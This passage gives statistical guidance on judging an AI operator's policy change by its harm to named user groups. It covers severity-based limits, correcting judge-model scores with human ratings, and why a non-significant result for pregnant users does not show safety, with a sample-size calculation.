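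Keeping the policy unchanged would require evidence of an overall benefit and, for every named group, an interval whose upper end lies below a limit set before the trial. The limit should depend on the severity of the harm, because a yes-or-no outcome counts a seizure the same as a minor side effect. Withdrawal is better if the policy causes severe harm and the operator can't identify the affected users or exempt their questions. It is also better if the benefit to everyone else disappears once the judge's scores are corrected using human ratings. Statistics can't determine how many prevented harms among healthy users would justify one additional harm to an ill user, so the operator should state the trade-off it has accepted and which users are worse off.

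The result for pregnant users is not significant, but the operator can't call the policy safe for them. The interval for the change in their harm rate runs from −8.5 to +10.5 points, so the data are compatible with a policy that doubles the rate from 10% to 20%. If the true increase were 5 points, a trial with this few pregnant users would find a significant effect about one time in ten. Suppose the operator would accept an increase of at most 2 points. Even if the policy truly had no effect on this group and humans rated every conversation, the trial would need about 7,100 pregnant users, rather than the 400 it had, for an 80% chance that an ordinary 95% interval falls entirely below that limit. Until the operator has enough data, it should report the effect on pregnant users as unknown, and it can keep them on the old policy while it enrols more.
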